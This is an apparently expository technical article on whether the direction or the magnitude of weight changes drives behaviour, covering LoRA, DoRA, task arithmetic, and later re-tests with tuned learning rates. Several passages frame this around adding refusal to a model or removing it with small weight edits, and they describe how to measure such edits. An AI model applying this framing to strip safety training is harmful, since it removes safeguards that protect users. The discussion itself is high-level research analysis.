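# Direction and magnitude in weight editing, task arithmetic and low-rank fine-tuning

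## Direction and magnitude of a weight change

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Weight editing changes some of those numbers in a trained model to change its behaviour. Any such change has a direction (the proportions in which the individual weights move) and a magnitude (how far they move altogether). Separating the two takes one line of arithmetic, but it is much harder to tell which one causes a change in behaviour. This question has come up in work on DoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains the length and the direction of weight vectors separately; on arithmetic with task vectors, which are differences between the weights of two models; and on rank-one edits, which alter a single stored fact or a model's tendency to refuse requests.

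Whether direction or magnitude determines the effect of a weight change matters to anyone who wants to add a safety behaviour to a model or stop others from removing it. If direction does, the hard part of an edit is finding the right direction, and the size can be adjusted afterwards. Capping the size of changes would then give little protection, because a small change in the right direction could be enough to remove the behaviour. If magnitude does, small changes are mostly harmless in any direction.

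### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. A layer receives a list of numbers x, the activations, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to get y = Wx. Each entry of y belongs to one neuron with its own weight vector w, and the entry is the dot product w · x: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, write the same quantity another way:

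w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

Here ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. The direction of w settles which patterns in the input the neuron responds to, and the length of w settles how strongly. This is the simplest argument for expecting direction to matter more, because a neuron with a longer w still responds to the same thing. (In y = Wx a neuron's weights form a row of W. Papers that multiply from the other side write them as a column, and the arithmetic stays the same.)

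Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers use query, key, value and output matrices to carry information from one word to another. Feed-forward layers then process each word's vector separately. Every layer adds its result to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

Developers pretrain a model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If W is a weight matrix before fine-tuning and W' is the same matrix afterwards, the weight change is ΔW = W' − W. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make the model behave safely. Developers typically show the model harmful requests together with answers that decline them (refusals), or reward the model for declining. Companies may also put separate filters around a model,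 but the model's tendency to refuse depends on the same weights as everything else it can do, and a further change to those weights can strengthen or remove it.

### Length, angle and rank

The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so w = (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The same calculation over all the entries of a matrix gives its Frobenius norm, ‖W‖. Dividing a vector by its length gives its direction, here (0.6, 0.8). Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) defines as the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change their cosine similarity.

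Matrices also have a rank. A matrix of rank one is the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ. Multiplying an input x by this matrix gives uvᵀx = (v · x)u, which is u scaled by how much of x lies along v. An input at right angles to v gives zero. The rank of a general matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

The singular value decomposition finds these pieces in a standard form:

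W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The input directions v₁, v₂, … and the output directions u₁, u₂, … each form a set of mutually orthogonal unit vectors. The matrix stretches each input direction vᵢ by a factor σᵢ, its singular value, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. All the magnitude is in the singular values, whose squares add up to ‖W‖². Keeping only the first r terms of the singular value decomposition gives the closest matrix of rank r. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) bases its theory of how much a low-rank change can achieve on this classical theorem.

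LoRA (low-rank adaptation) turns this into a training method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to fine-tune GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, without storing a fresh copy of all of them for every task. They froze W and trained only an addition to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, so their product BA has the same shape as W and a rank of at most r. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. A GPT-3 query matrix is 12,288 × 12,288 and contains about 151 million numbers, while A and B at rank 4 contain about 98,000 in total.

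The factor α/r scales the weight change. Researchers choose α by hand, and dividing by r keeps the change from growing merely because the rank does. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* but add that experiments favour α = 2r, which makes the factor a constant 2. Once A and B are trained, α/r affects only the magnitude of the change. During training it also scales the gradients, and Hu and colleagues found that tuning α was roughly equivalent to tuning the learning rate.

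A useful weight change can need very few directions, at least on the tasks that Hu and colleagues tried. With rank-one changes to the query and value matrices, GPT-3 scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries and 91.3% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. With rank 64, it scored 73.5% and 91.4%. Hu and colleagues did not expect such low ranks to work for every task, and named a task in a new language as a likely exception. Ordinary fine-tuning puts no limit on rank. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counted the singular values of such an update that exceeded 1% of the largest and got 97% of full rank. The same count on the difference between two random initialisations of the model, which is pure noise, gave 99.6%, so the count alone hardly distinguishes fine-tuning from noise. Since a rank-one change is enough on some tasks,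 most of the directions in a full update are probably incidental. Counts of directions, like angles, mean little unless they are compared with what chance would produce.

### Three things people measure

Writers on weight editing use "magnitude" and "direction" for three different pairs of quantities, and a finding about one pair may not hold for another.

Direction and magnitude can describe a single weight vector, the whole matrix, or the change itself. For a single vector, usually a column of W, they give the angle through which the column has turned and the factor by which its length has changed. DoRA works at this level. For the whole matrix, treated as one long vector, one compares ‖W'‖ with ‖W‖ and takes the cosine between W and W'. The change has length ‖ΔW‖ and direction ΔW/‖ΔW‖, described without reference to the original weights. Multiplying a task vector by one half before adding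 it to a model halves the magnitude of the change.

A vector with two entries is enough to show that direction and magnitude can change separately. We can add different changes to w = (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Change | Length of the change | New vector | Length of the new vector | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (3.3, 4.4) | 5.50 (+10%) | 0° |
| (−0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | (2.6, 4.3) | 5.02 (+0.5%) | 5.7° |
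| (−0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | (2.2, 4.6) | 5.10 (+2%) | 11.3° |

The changes (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.3) are equally long. The first lies along w and only lengthens it, while the second is perpendicular to w and almost entirely turns it. The bottom row doubles (−0.4, 0.3), which alters only the magnitude of the change but mainly makes w turn further. So finding that a task vector's scaling coefficient matters a great deal does not show that the length of the weights matters.

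Columns and matrices can disagree just as sharply. Let W have the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and suppose that an edit lengthens the left column by 10% and shortens the right one by 10%. Neither column has turned at all. But the change to the matrix has the columns (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.3), its dot product with W is zero, and its length is a tenth of ‖W‖. The matrix as a whole has therefore turned by 5.7° and grown by only 0.5%. What looks like pure magnitude column by column is nearly pure direction for the matrix. (The reverse cannot happen: if the matrix keeps its direction, every column in it does too.)

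Published measures also differ in whether they capture magnitude or direction. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite imagery, reports the relative weight change ρ = ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ separately from how well the main directions of W are preserved and how many directions take part in ΔW. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) uses the singular value decomposition to measure both magnitude and direction. It measures magnitude by dividing each singular value of ΔW by the corresponding one of W, and direction by the cosine between the corresponding singular vectors.

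### Why most changes show up as turning

Let ρ be the length of a change divided by the length of the vector it changes, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the two. The change multiplies the vector's length by √(1 + 2ρc + ρ²). If the change is perpendicular to the vector, c is zero and the formula reduces to Pythagoras's theorem. The vector then lengthens by a fraction of about ρ²/2 and turns by about ρ radians. For ρ = 0.1, it lengthens by 0.5% and turns by 5.7°, as in the table; for ρ = 0.01, the figures are 0.005% and 0.57°. Because the turn is proportional to ρ and the lengthening to ρ², a small change mostly turns the vector unless c is well away from zero.

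In high dimensions, the cosine c between two random directions is almost always close to zero. If one vector of length 1 lies along the first of p coordinate axes and another points in a random direction, the cosine between them is the first entry of the random vector. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average cosine is zero. The squares of the random vector's p entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average squared cosine is 1/p, and a typical cosine has a size of about 1/√p. In 12,288 dimensions, the length of a column in GPT-3's query matrix, that is about 0.009, which corresponds to an angle about half a degree away from a right angle.

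Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the full distribution of the angle θ between two random directions in p dimensions. Its density is proportional to (sin θ)^(p−2). In two dimensions, every angle is equally likely. In three, an angle 5.7° away from 90° is still 99.5% as likely as 90° itself. In 12,288 dimensions, it is about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ times as likely. They also prove that the probability of the angle differing from 90° by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially as p grows.

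Changes that come from training are not random, but many of them are also nearly perpendicular to the original weights. Hu and colleagues measured a query matrix W halfway through GPT-3's layers. Its length was 61.95, and the length of its rank-4 LoRA change ΔW was 6.91. When they projected W onto the input and output directions that ΔW uses, the projection had a length of only 0.32. They did not report an angle, but these figures imply that the cosine between W and ΔW is at most 0.32/61.95, or about 0.005. The matrix therefore turned by 6.4° and lengthened by about 0.6%. In their rank-64 run, where the change had length 3.57, the matrix turned by 3.3° and its length changed by at most about 0.3%.

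When a fine-tuned model's weights have mostly turned and hardly grown, a random change of the same size would have had the same effect on their direction and length. The measurement therefore cannot show that the turn altered the model's behaviour. Testing that requires an intervention, such as training only the directions, or restoring the old lengths and seeing what is lost.

The same GPT-3 figures show that a slight turn of the whole matrix can greatly increase its magnitude along a few directions. The projection of 0.32 is small, but it is sixteen times the 0.02 that random directions gave. Hu and colleagues concluded that the change amplifies features that W already has but does not emphasise, by a factor of about 21.5 (6.91 divided by 0.32).

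Near-orthogonality is what we would expect by chance, and trained vectors often depart from it. Luisto computed the cosines between the input vectors for the words and word fragments in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model. The vectors have 768 entries, so cosines would typically be about 0.04 in either direction by chance. The average was 0.27. Weight changes can also agree more than they would by chance. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) trained a video-search model twice with LoRA, changing only the random seed, and the two weight changes had a cosine of 0.29. That is far more agreement than we would expect by chance across 48 large matrices, but it corresponds to an angle of 73°, so the two runs still changed the weights in mostly different directions.

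A more extreme case comes from *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which trained models of 3 to 4 billion weights by two methods. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that follows gradients; evolution strategies perturb the weights at random and move towards the perturbations that score well. The two methods reached matching accuracies, but the cosine between their weight changes on a number puzzle was about 0.0001. That is effectively a right angle, though still a few times the cosine two random directions would give in so many dimensions. The paper's theory predicts a cosine of about √(r/d), where d is the number of weights and r is the number of directions relevant to the task, and an estimate of r ≈ 100 gives the right order of magnitude. If that account is correct, the changes agree in the hundred or so dimensions that matter, but the billions of irrelevant dimensions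 bring the overall cosine close to zero.

### Distance in weight space and effect on the model

The length of a weight change does not measure the size of its effect, partly because a network may contain layers that cancel the scale of the weights. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, rescales each neuron's output to have a fixed spread across a batch of examples. *Norm matters* (Hoffer, Banner and colleagues, 2018) expresses the result as BN(‖w‖ŵx) = BN(ŵx), where ŵ is the direction of w. Doubling w therefore leaves the output unchanged, and in such a layer only the direction of the weights affects the function.

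The length of w still affects later training, however. Hoffer and colleagues show that under plain gradient descent, each step changes the direction of w by an amount proportional to 1/‖w‖², so a vector twice as long turns a quarter as fast at the same learning rate. Lengthening w can therefore leave every output unchanged but make the layer change more slowly in later training.

The batch-normalisation argument does not apply directly to language models, which use other kinds of normalisation. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) points out that layer normalisation cancels scale only when the layer's whole weight matrix grows by one common factor; lengthening a single neuron's weights changes the output. Many transformers use RMSNorm, a simpler relative that divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging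 to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) states that the residual stream can grow by any positive factor without changing the model's output, provided that everything written into it grows by the same factor, because RMSNorm removes the factor each time the stream is read. Enlarging only one of the contributing matrices increases its share of the sum, so the magnitude of an edit to a single matrix in a transformer does, in general, affect the output.

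Scale can also cancel between neighbouring layers. The standard case, given in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), is a layer that ends in a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying this layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Which changes cancel depends on the function between the layers, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) collect the known cases in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. If the function squares its input, for instance, doubling the earlier layer's weights requires dividing the later layer's by four. With the S-shaped tanh function, the only change that cancels is flipping the sign of both layers' weights.

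Transformers also have weights that can be rescaled without changing the model. Many of their feed-forward layers have an "up" matrix whose output passes into a "down" matrix, and Li and Shen show that dividing the down matrix by any factor applied to the up matrix cancels the rescaling exactly. Doubling the up matrix and halving the down matrix therefore changes them by 100% and 50% under the relative measure ρ but leaves the model's output the same. LoRA has the same redundancy, since (2B)(½A) = BA, so the length of A or B alone does not show how large the weight change is.

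The direction of a weight matrix can also change without affecting the model's outputs. Li and Shen note that multiplying an attention head's value matrix by any invertible matrix, and its output matrix by the inverse, leaves the head's output unchanged. Multiplying both by −1 is a special case that reverses each matrix's direction, giving it a cosine similarity of −1 with the original.

These symmetries prove that neither number measures effect, but they probably explain little of what happens in ordinary fine-tuning. Kosson and colleagues note that where scale cancels, the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so it does not push the weights along the direction that has no effect. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, that models that start from the same pretrained weights tend to keep their hidden units in the same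 roles.

In practice, curvature matters more than length. The loss is the measure of the model's errors that training is meant to reduce. Near a minimum, a small change δ raises it by about ½δᵀHδ, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Song and Zheng describe how the spread of H's eigenvalues determines how far one can move from a minimum before performance suffers. For example, suppose the curvature is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.00005 in the second, a ratio of ten thousand. Length still gives an upper bound. If L is the greatest curvature anywhere, the loss of the average of two models exceeds the mean of their losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between them. In flat directions, the actual excess is far below this bound.

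The difference between direction and magnitude also appears in trained models. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* trained a search model to attend to the order of events in a video and measured how much of its general search ability survived. Plain fine-tuning of all the weights produced a change of length 16.5, and adding a training term called the "keep loss" produced one only 4% shorter, at 15.8. Yet on general queries, the plainly trained model ranked the right item first 50.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the model trained with the keep loss. The plainly trained model's vectors had an average cosine of 0.673 with the original model's, compared with 0.941 with the keep loss. In the LoRA versions of the experiment, the keep loss changed the direction of the weight change but left its size about the same. This is only one model and one task, but it is a clear example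 of an update's direction determining what it damages.

### How to judge an edit

Neither the length nor the angle of a weight change measures its effect, so an edit has to be tested on three properties of the model's behaviour.

Efficacy means that the edit has its intended effect. To measure it for an edit meant to add refusal, one sends the model harmful requests, preferably ones not used to make the edit, and counts how many it declines. For an edit meant to remove refusal, one counts how many it answers.

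Specificity means that the edit leaves other behaviour unchanged. The model should still answer harmless requests, including those that merely sound dangerous, and its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge should hold up. Either efficacy or specificity is trivial to achieve alone, since a model that declines everything declines every harmful request, and an edit of length zero changes no other behaviour. In a single layer, the edit changes the output for an input x by ΔWx, so achieving both requires ΔWx to be large for the target inputs and close to zero for all others. A rank-one change uvᵀ does this to the extent that v is aligned with the target inputs and orthogonal to the rest. Whether such a v exists for a real behaviour such as refusal is an empirical question.

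An edit is persistent if its effect survives further training or further edits. Persistence depends on what the later training or edits are. For example, an effect may survive a thousand steps of fine-tuning on cooking recipes but disappear after ten steps on harmful requests with compliant answers. In high dimensions, a later change unrelated to the edit is almost orthogonal to it and so removes almost none of it from the weights, but this does not guarantee that the effect persists. Evolution strategies and GRPO reached the same accuracy through weight changes orthogonal to each other, and later training could similarly undo a behaviour while leaving the original edit almost unchanged.

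## DoRA: training magnitude and direction separately

Distinguishing the effects of length and direction requires a method that controls them separately. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *DoRA*. Their method, weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, gives each column of a weight matrix its own trainable length and uses LoRA to change only the column's direction. They reported large gains over LoRA and attributed them to this separation. Their measurements support that explanation only weakly, and most of the gains disappeared in 2026 when other researchers tuned the learning rates of both methods.

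### The debt to weight normalization

The idea comes from weight normalization, which Salimans and Kingma introduced in 2016 for training networks from scratch. They replaced each weight vector w with g·v/‖v‖, where the number g sets the length and the vector v sets only the direction. The network can still represent the same functions, but training takes a different path. Gradient descent uses one learning rate for every direction, so it works best when the gradients vary by similar amounts in all directions (that is, when their covariance matrix is close to the identity). Liu and colleagues cite weight normalization as a way to get closer to this condition and so converge faster.

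Weight normalization trains magnitude and direction from scratch, so it is sensitive to their starting values. DoRA avoids this problem by starting with the magnitudes and directions of a pretrained matrix, which already work.

### Do length and direction change together?

Before designing DoRA, Liu and colleagues used the same decomposition to look for differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Suppose that a matrix has k columns, that column n has length mₙ before training and mₙ′ afterwards, and that θₙ is the angle through which it has turned. They defined two averages:

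ΔM = (1/k) Σ |mₙ′ − mₙ|

ΔD = (1/k) Σ (1 − cos θₙ)

ΔM is the average change in column length, and ΔD is zero if no column has changed direction. The DoRA paper computes both for the query and value matrices of VL-BART, a model that answers questions about images and writes captions, during fine-tuning on four image-text tasks. It uses four checkpoints, three during training and one at the end, and plots ΔM against ΔD with one point for each layer at each checkpoint.

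The correlation between ΔD and ΔM was −0.62 for full fine-tuning and 0.83 for LoRA. In full fine-tuning, matrices that changed more in direction tended to change less in magnitude, while in LoRA the two changes grew together. Liu and colleagues argued from this difference that LoRA cannot easily combine a small change in direction with a large change in magnitude, or the reverse, perhaps because learning both at once is too complex for it. They took DoRA's correlation of −0.31 as evidence that it has a greater capacity to learn than LoRA.

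This is a lot to conclude from one model, two kinds of matrix and four checkpoints. The checkpoints are also not independent, since they come from the same run and each starts from the weights of the one before. More importantly, simple geometry can produce a positive correlation regardless of what the method can learn.

Let ρ and c again be the relative size of a change and its cosine with the column. For small ρ, a column of length m contributes approximately the following to the two averages:

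change in length ≈ m |ρc + ½ρ²(1 − c²)|

1 − cos θ ≈ ½ρ²(1 − c²)

Now let the change grow along a fixed line, so that ρ increases and c stays the same. Unless c is very close to zero, ΔM grows in proportion to ρ and ΔD in proportion to ρ². If c is exactly zero, both grow with ρ², and ΔM is simply m times ΔD. Either way the two rise together. Here are some values for a column of length 1:

| Size of the change (ρ) | Cosine with the column (c) | ΔM | ΔD |
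|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0022 | 0.00020 |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.0048 | 0.00078 |
| 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.0111 | 0.0031 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.00080 |
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.0206 | 0.00058 |

In the top three rows, only the size of the change increases, and the correlation between ΔM and ΔD is above 0.99. If we keep the size at 0.04 and raise the cosine from 0 to 0.5, ΔM goes up and ΔD goes down. So the sign of the correlation depends on whether the points on the plot differ mainly in the size of the change or mainly in its angle to the original weights.

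LoRA's change starts at zero and grows during training, so its checkpoints may differ mostly in the size of that change. Full fine-tuning may have made most of its changes before the first checkpoint, in which case differences in angle between layers would dominate. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the correlations as well as a difference in capacity does. ΔM also depends on the columns' original lengths. For the same percentage change, a layer with long columns gets a larger ΔM than a layer with short ones, while ΔD is unaffected.

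DoRA's negative correlation is even less surprising, because DoRA rescales each column after changing it, which by construction removes the slight lengthening that a perpendicular change causes in LoRA.

### How DoRA works

DoRA computes the new weight matrix as follows:

W′ = m (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

W and BA are the same as in LoRA. The norm here is a list with one length for each column, and m is a list of trainable numbers, also one for each column. DoRA divides each column of W + BA by its length, which leaves only a direction, and multiplies the result by that column's entry in m. (As He and colleagues describe it, the norm runs over the input dimension, which gives each neuron one length.)

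At the start, m holds the column lengths of W and B is zero, so W′ equals W, as in LoRA. Training then adjusts m, B and A. Afterwards one can compute W′ once and store it as an ordinary matrix, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

DoRA has few extra numbers to train. For GPT-3's query matrix, m would add 12,288 numbers to the roughly 98,000 that LoRA trains at rank 4. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, adding m raised the trainable share of the model from 0.83% to 0.84%.

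DoRA can reach every matrix that LoRA can reach at the same rank, by setting m to the column lengths of W + BA. It can also reach matrices that LoRA cannot. In the earlier two-column example, lengthening one column by 10% and shortening the other by 10% is a change of rank two. Rank-one LoRA cannot make that change, but DoRA can make it by adjusting m alone and leaving BA at zero. In a large matrix, rescaling every column by a different factor generally takes a change of full rank. A given task may or may not need this extra freedom.

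### The gradients, and the term that the experiments dropped

The case for faster training rests on how DoRA divides up the gradient. For a single column, let v be the column of W + BA, let v̂ be its direction v/‖v‖, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the finished column of W′. Then:

gradient for m = g · v̂

gradient for v = (m/‖v‖) (g − (g · v̂)v̂)

The gradient for m is the component of g along the column, and the gradient for v is the rest of g multiplied by m/‖v‖. For the column (3, 4) with g = (1, 0), the direction v̂ is (0.6, 0.8), so the gradient for m is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from g leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to the column. At the start of training m/‖v‖ is 1, so this is also the gradient for v. A small step against it turns the column and barely changes its length.

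Liu and colleagues also use these gradients to explain DoRA's negative correlation. They compare two updates of equal length, one of which turns the column less. That update must lie closer to the column's direction, so it has the larger gradient for m and changes the column's length more. The argument is correct, but it assumes equal-length updates at the start of training. Any small change of a fixed size to a vector involves the same trade-off, whichever method produced it, so the argument cannot show that DoRA learns better.

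Calculating the exact gradient takes extra memory, because ‖W + BA‖ itself depends on B and A. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the norm as a constant when computing gradients, while still updating its value at every step. The gradient for m stays the same, but the gradient for v becomes:

gradient for v = (m/‖v‖) g

This drops the projection, the subtraction of (g · v̂)v̂ that made the gradient perpendicular to the column. In the example, v now receives all of (1, 0). But Liu and colleagues had named the projection as one of two features that improve training, along with the factor m/‖v‖.

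Dropping the projection made almost no difference to accuracy and reduced training memory. On LLaMA-7B, average accuracy fell from 78.3% to 78.1%, and memory fell by 24.4%, from 37.3 to 28.2 gigabytes. On VL-BART, the average score rose from 77.3 to 77.4, and memory fell by 12.4%. Liu and colleagues used the version without the projection in all their later experiments, so it cannot explain the results that made DoRA well known.

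The remaining factor m/‖v‖ cannot explain much either, at least early in training, because it starts at 1 and stays close to 1 while the column lengths have barely changed. With the norm held constant, B and A therefore receive exactly the same gradients as in LoRA at the first step. Any advantage must come from training m or from rescaling each column when the model computes its output.

### The gains reported in 2024

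The main test was commonsense reasoning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four of Meta's openly released LLaMA language models on the combined training data of eight question-answering tasks. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight tasks.

| Model | LoRA | DoRA at half the rank | DoRA at the same rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 77.5 | 78.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
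| LLaMA2-7B | 77.6 | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 80.8 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

With half of LoRA's rank, and so about half as many trainable parameters, DoRA still beat LoRA on every model, by more than four points on LLaMA3-8B. But on LLaMA2-7B, DoRA did better at half of LoRA's rank than at the same rank, which suggests that differences of about a point may come from training settings or chance.

Liu and colleagues tuned DoRA's learning rate for each model, but not LoRA's. For the older models, they took LoRA's scores from an earlier benchmark. They ran LoRA themselves on LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, but used that benchmark's training settings. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, so a method with a badly chosen rate can score lower even if its design is just as good.

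Something like this probably happened in their test of different ranks on LLaMA-7B. LoRA averaged 39.5% at rank 4, 40.7% at rank 8, 70.9% at rank 16 and 74.7% at rank 32, then fell to 65.8% at rank 64. DoRA averaged 61.9%, 77.9%, 77.5%, 78.4% and 72.1% at the same ranks. The 37-point gap at rank 8 looks like strong evidence that separating length from direction helps most when few directions are available.

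But the scores on individual tasks suggest that LoRA's training went wrong at some ranks and that the model often failed to give a usable answer. At rank 4, LoRA scored 2.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which guessing would score about 50%. On HellaSwag, where guessing among four endings would score 25%, it scored 11.8% at rank 8 and 17.6% at rank 64. A model with too few trainable directions should do no worse than guessing. DoRA also did poorly on HellaSwag at some ranks, scoring 25.4% at rank 4 and 40.7% at rank 64, compared with 87.2% at rank 32. It did better than LoRA in these settings, but that does not show that LoRA lacked the capacity to learn the tasks.

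DoRA's gains were more modest on images and video. On four image-text tasks with VL-BART, DoRA averaged 77.4, LoRA 76.5 and full fine-tuning 77.3. On four video-text tasks, DoRA averaged 85.4, LoRA 83.5 and full fine-tuning 87.5. Liu and colleagues also tried LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model connected to an image encoder, this time using the same configuration for LoRA and DoRA. Full fine-tuning scored 66.5, LoRA 66.9 and DoRA 67.6. The LLaVA result doesn't fit well with the idea that DoRA gains by resembling full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning did worst. Liu and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning had overfitted.

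### Re-tests with tuned learning rates

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 papers that proposed improvements to LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. They counted a paper as having tuned the rate only if it tried at least three values for the LoRA baseline on a GPT-type language model. By this standard, *DoRA* varied the rank but did not tune the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples used in each training step).

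They then compared LoRA with nine of its variants, including DoRA, on models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights. For each method, they tried learning rates across several orders of magnitude, with four values in each, and recorded the best accuracy. These best accuracies were mostly within 1 to 2 percentage points of one another. On mathematics with Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another.

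The best learning rates could differ widely. PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts A and B from the largest singular values of W, needed a rate about ten times lower than LoRA's on Qwen3-0.6B. Lee and colleagues attribute this to curvature. In the standard theory, an efficient learning rate lies between 1/λ and 2/λ, where λ is the greatest curvature of the loss, and larger rates make training diverge. At the start of training, PiSSA had about ten times LoRA's curvature. Comparing the two at a single learning rate would have favoured one for reasons unrelated to how good a model it could produce.

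DoRA's best learning rates were close to LoRA's, as one would expect if B and A start with the same gradients in both methods. This makes the two methods fairly simple to compare. The table below shows each method's peak accuracy, in per cent. Gemma-3-1B is a small model from Google.

| Model and task | Rank | LoRA | DoRA | DoRA minus LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 8 | 49.05 | 49.07 | +0.02 |
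| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 128 | 49.60 | 49.45 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, following instructions | 128 | 28.20 | 27.42 | −0.78 |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics | 128 | 20.46 | 20.96 | +0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 8 | 32.94 | 33.62 | +0.68 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 32 | 34.62 | 35.16 | +0.54 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 128 | 35.91 | 36.41 | +0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, writing code | 8 | 36.10 | 33.80 | −2.30 |
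| Llama-2-7B, writing code | 32 | 37.65 | 37.40 | −0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B, writing code | 128 | 37.55 | 38.30 | +0.75 |

DoRA has a small lead in mathematics on Gemma and Llama. On Llama-2-13B, its lead at rank 128 was 0.53 points. It leads often enough that it may have a real advantage of about half a point on this kind of task, but it is hard to be sure. Lee and colleagues trained the Llama models only once at each setting, and on Gemma the standard deviation over three runs was 0.79 points for LoRA and 0.57 for DoRA. Each Llama-2-7B peak is also the best of about twenty combinations of learning rate and batch size, so luck will have raised it a little.

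He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments. They compared 20 variants on 22 tasks in language generation, language understanding and image classification, and found that a well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of them. The learning rate mattered more than any other setting. Lee and colleagues note that this comparison used language models of a single size, with a fixed rank and training length, all of which they varied in their own study. Since the two studies have different gaps, their agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one choice of model or rank. Some variants may still beat a well-tuned LoRA, because He and colleagues' finding covers only most of them.

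### What is left of the case for DoRA

The 2026 comparisons suggest that DoRA may still have some advantages, most plausibly at low rank, where LoRA has the fewest directions and DoRA's separate lengths add proportionally more freedom. On Gemma-3-1B at rank 8, DoRA's best result beat LoRA's by 1.1 points in mathematics and 0.95 in writing code. But on Qwen3-0.6B at the same rank the two were level, and on Llama-2-7B LoRA was 2.3 points ahead in writing code. Lee and colleagues also tested commonsense reasoning at rank 4 on Gemma. With tuned learning rates, all ten methods peaked at about 37%, whereas DoRA had led LoRA by 22 points in the original rank-4 test on LLaMA-7B. The model and the amount of training data were different, but if LoRA always failed at low rank on these tasks, it should have fallen behind here too.

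DoRA might instead be less sensitive to a poorly chosen learning rate, which would help anyone who cannot search for a good one. Some of Lee and colleagues' results suggest this. On Qwen3-0.6B at rank 128 and a learning rate of 0.000002, far below the best value, DoRA scored 36.8% and LoRA 21.5%. LoRA learns slowly at low rates because B starts at zero, and as He and colleagues explain, A receives no gradient until B has moved. DoRA also starts with B at zero, but m has a gradient from the first step, which may have helped. PiSSA got a similar benefit without training the lengths. It changes only the starting values of A and B, and it scored 38.1% at the same rate.

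The pattern does not carry over to other models, so DoRA is not reliably more robust than LoRA. At the lowest learning rates tried on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-2-7B, the two methods scored about the same. At high rates, the better method depended on the model. With Qwen3-0.6B at rank 8, a batch size of 128 and a rate of about 0.0036, DoRA averaged 46.1% and LoRA 31.3%, though LoRA's scores varied enormously between runs. With Llama-2-7B at rank 8, a batch size of 16 and a rate of 0.002, LoRA still scored 27.7% in mathematics, while DoRA had fallen to 1.6%.

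Lee and colleagues did not test models that process images, so their results neither confirm nor refute DoRA's results on VL-BART and LLaVA. They measured only accuracy on the new task, and they note that a variant might have other advantages, such as making the model forget less of what it already knew. In the terms used for judging edits, these comparisons measure efficacy and provide very little evidence about specificity or persistence.

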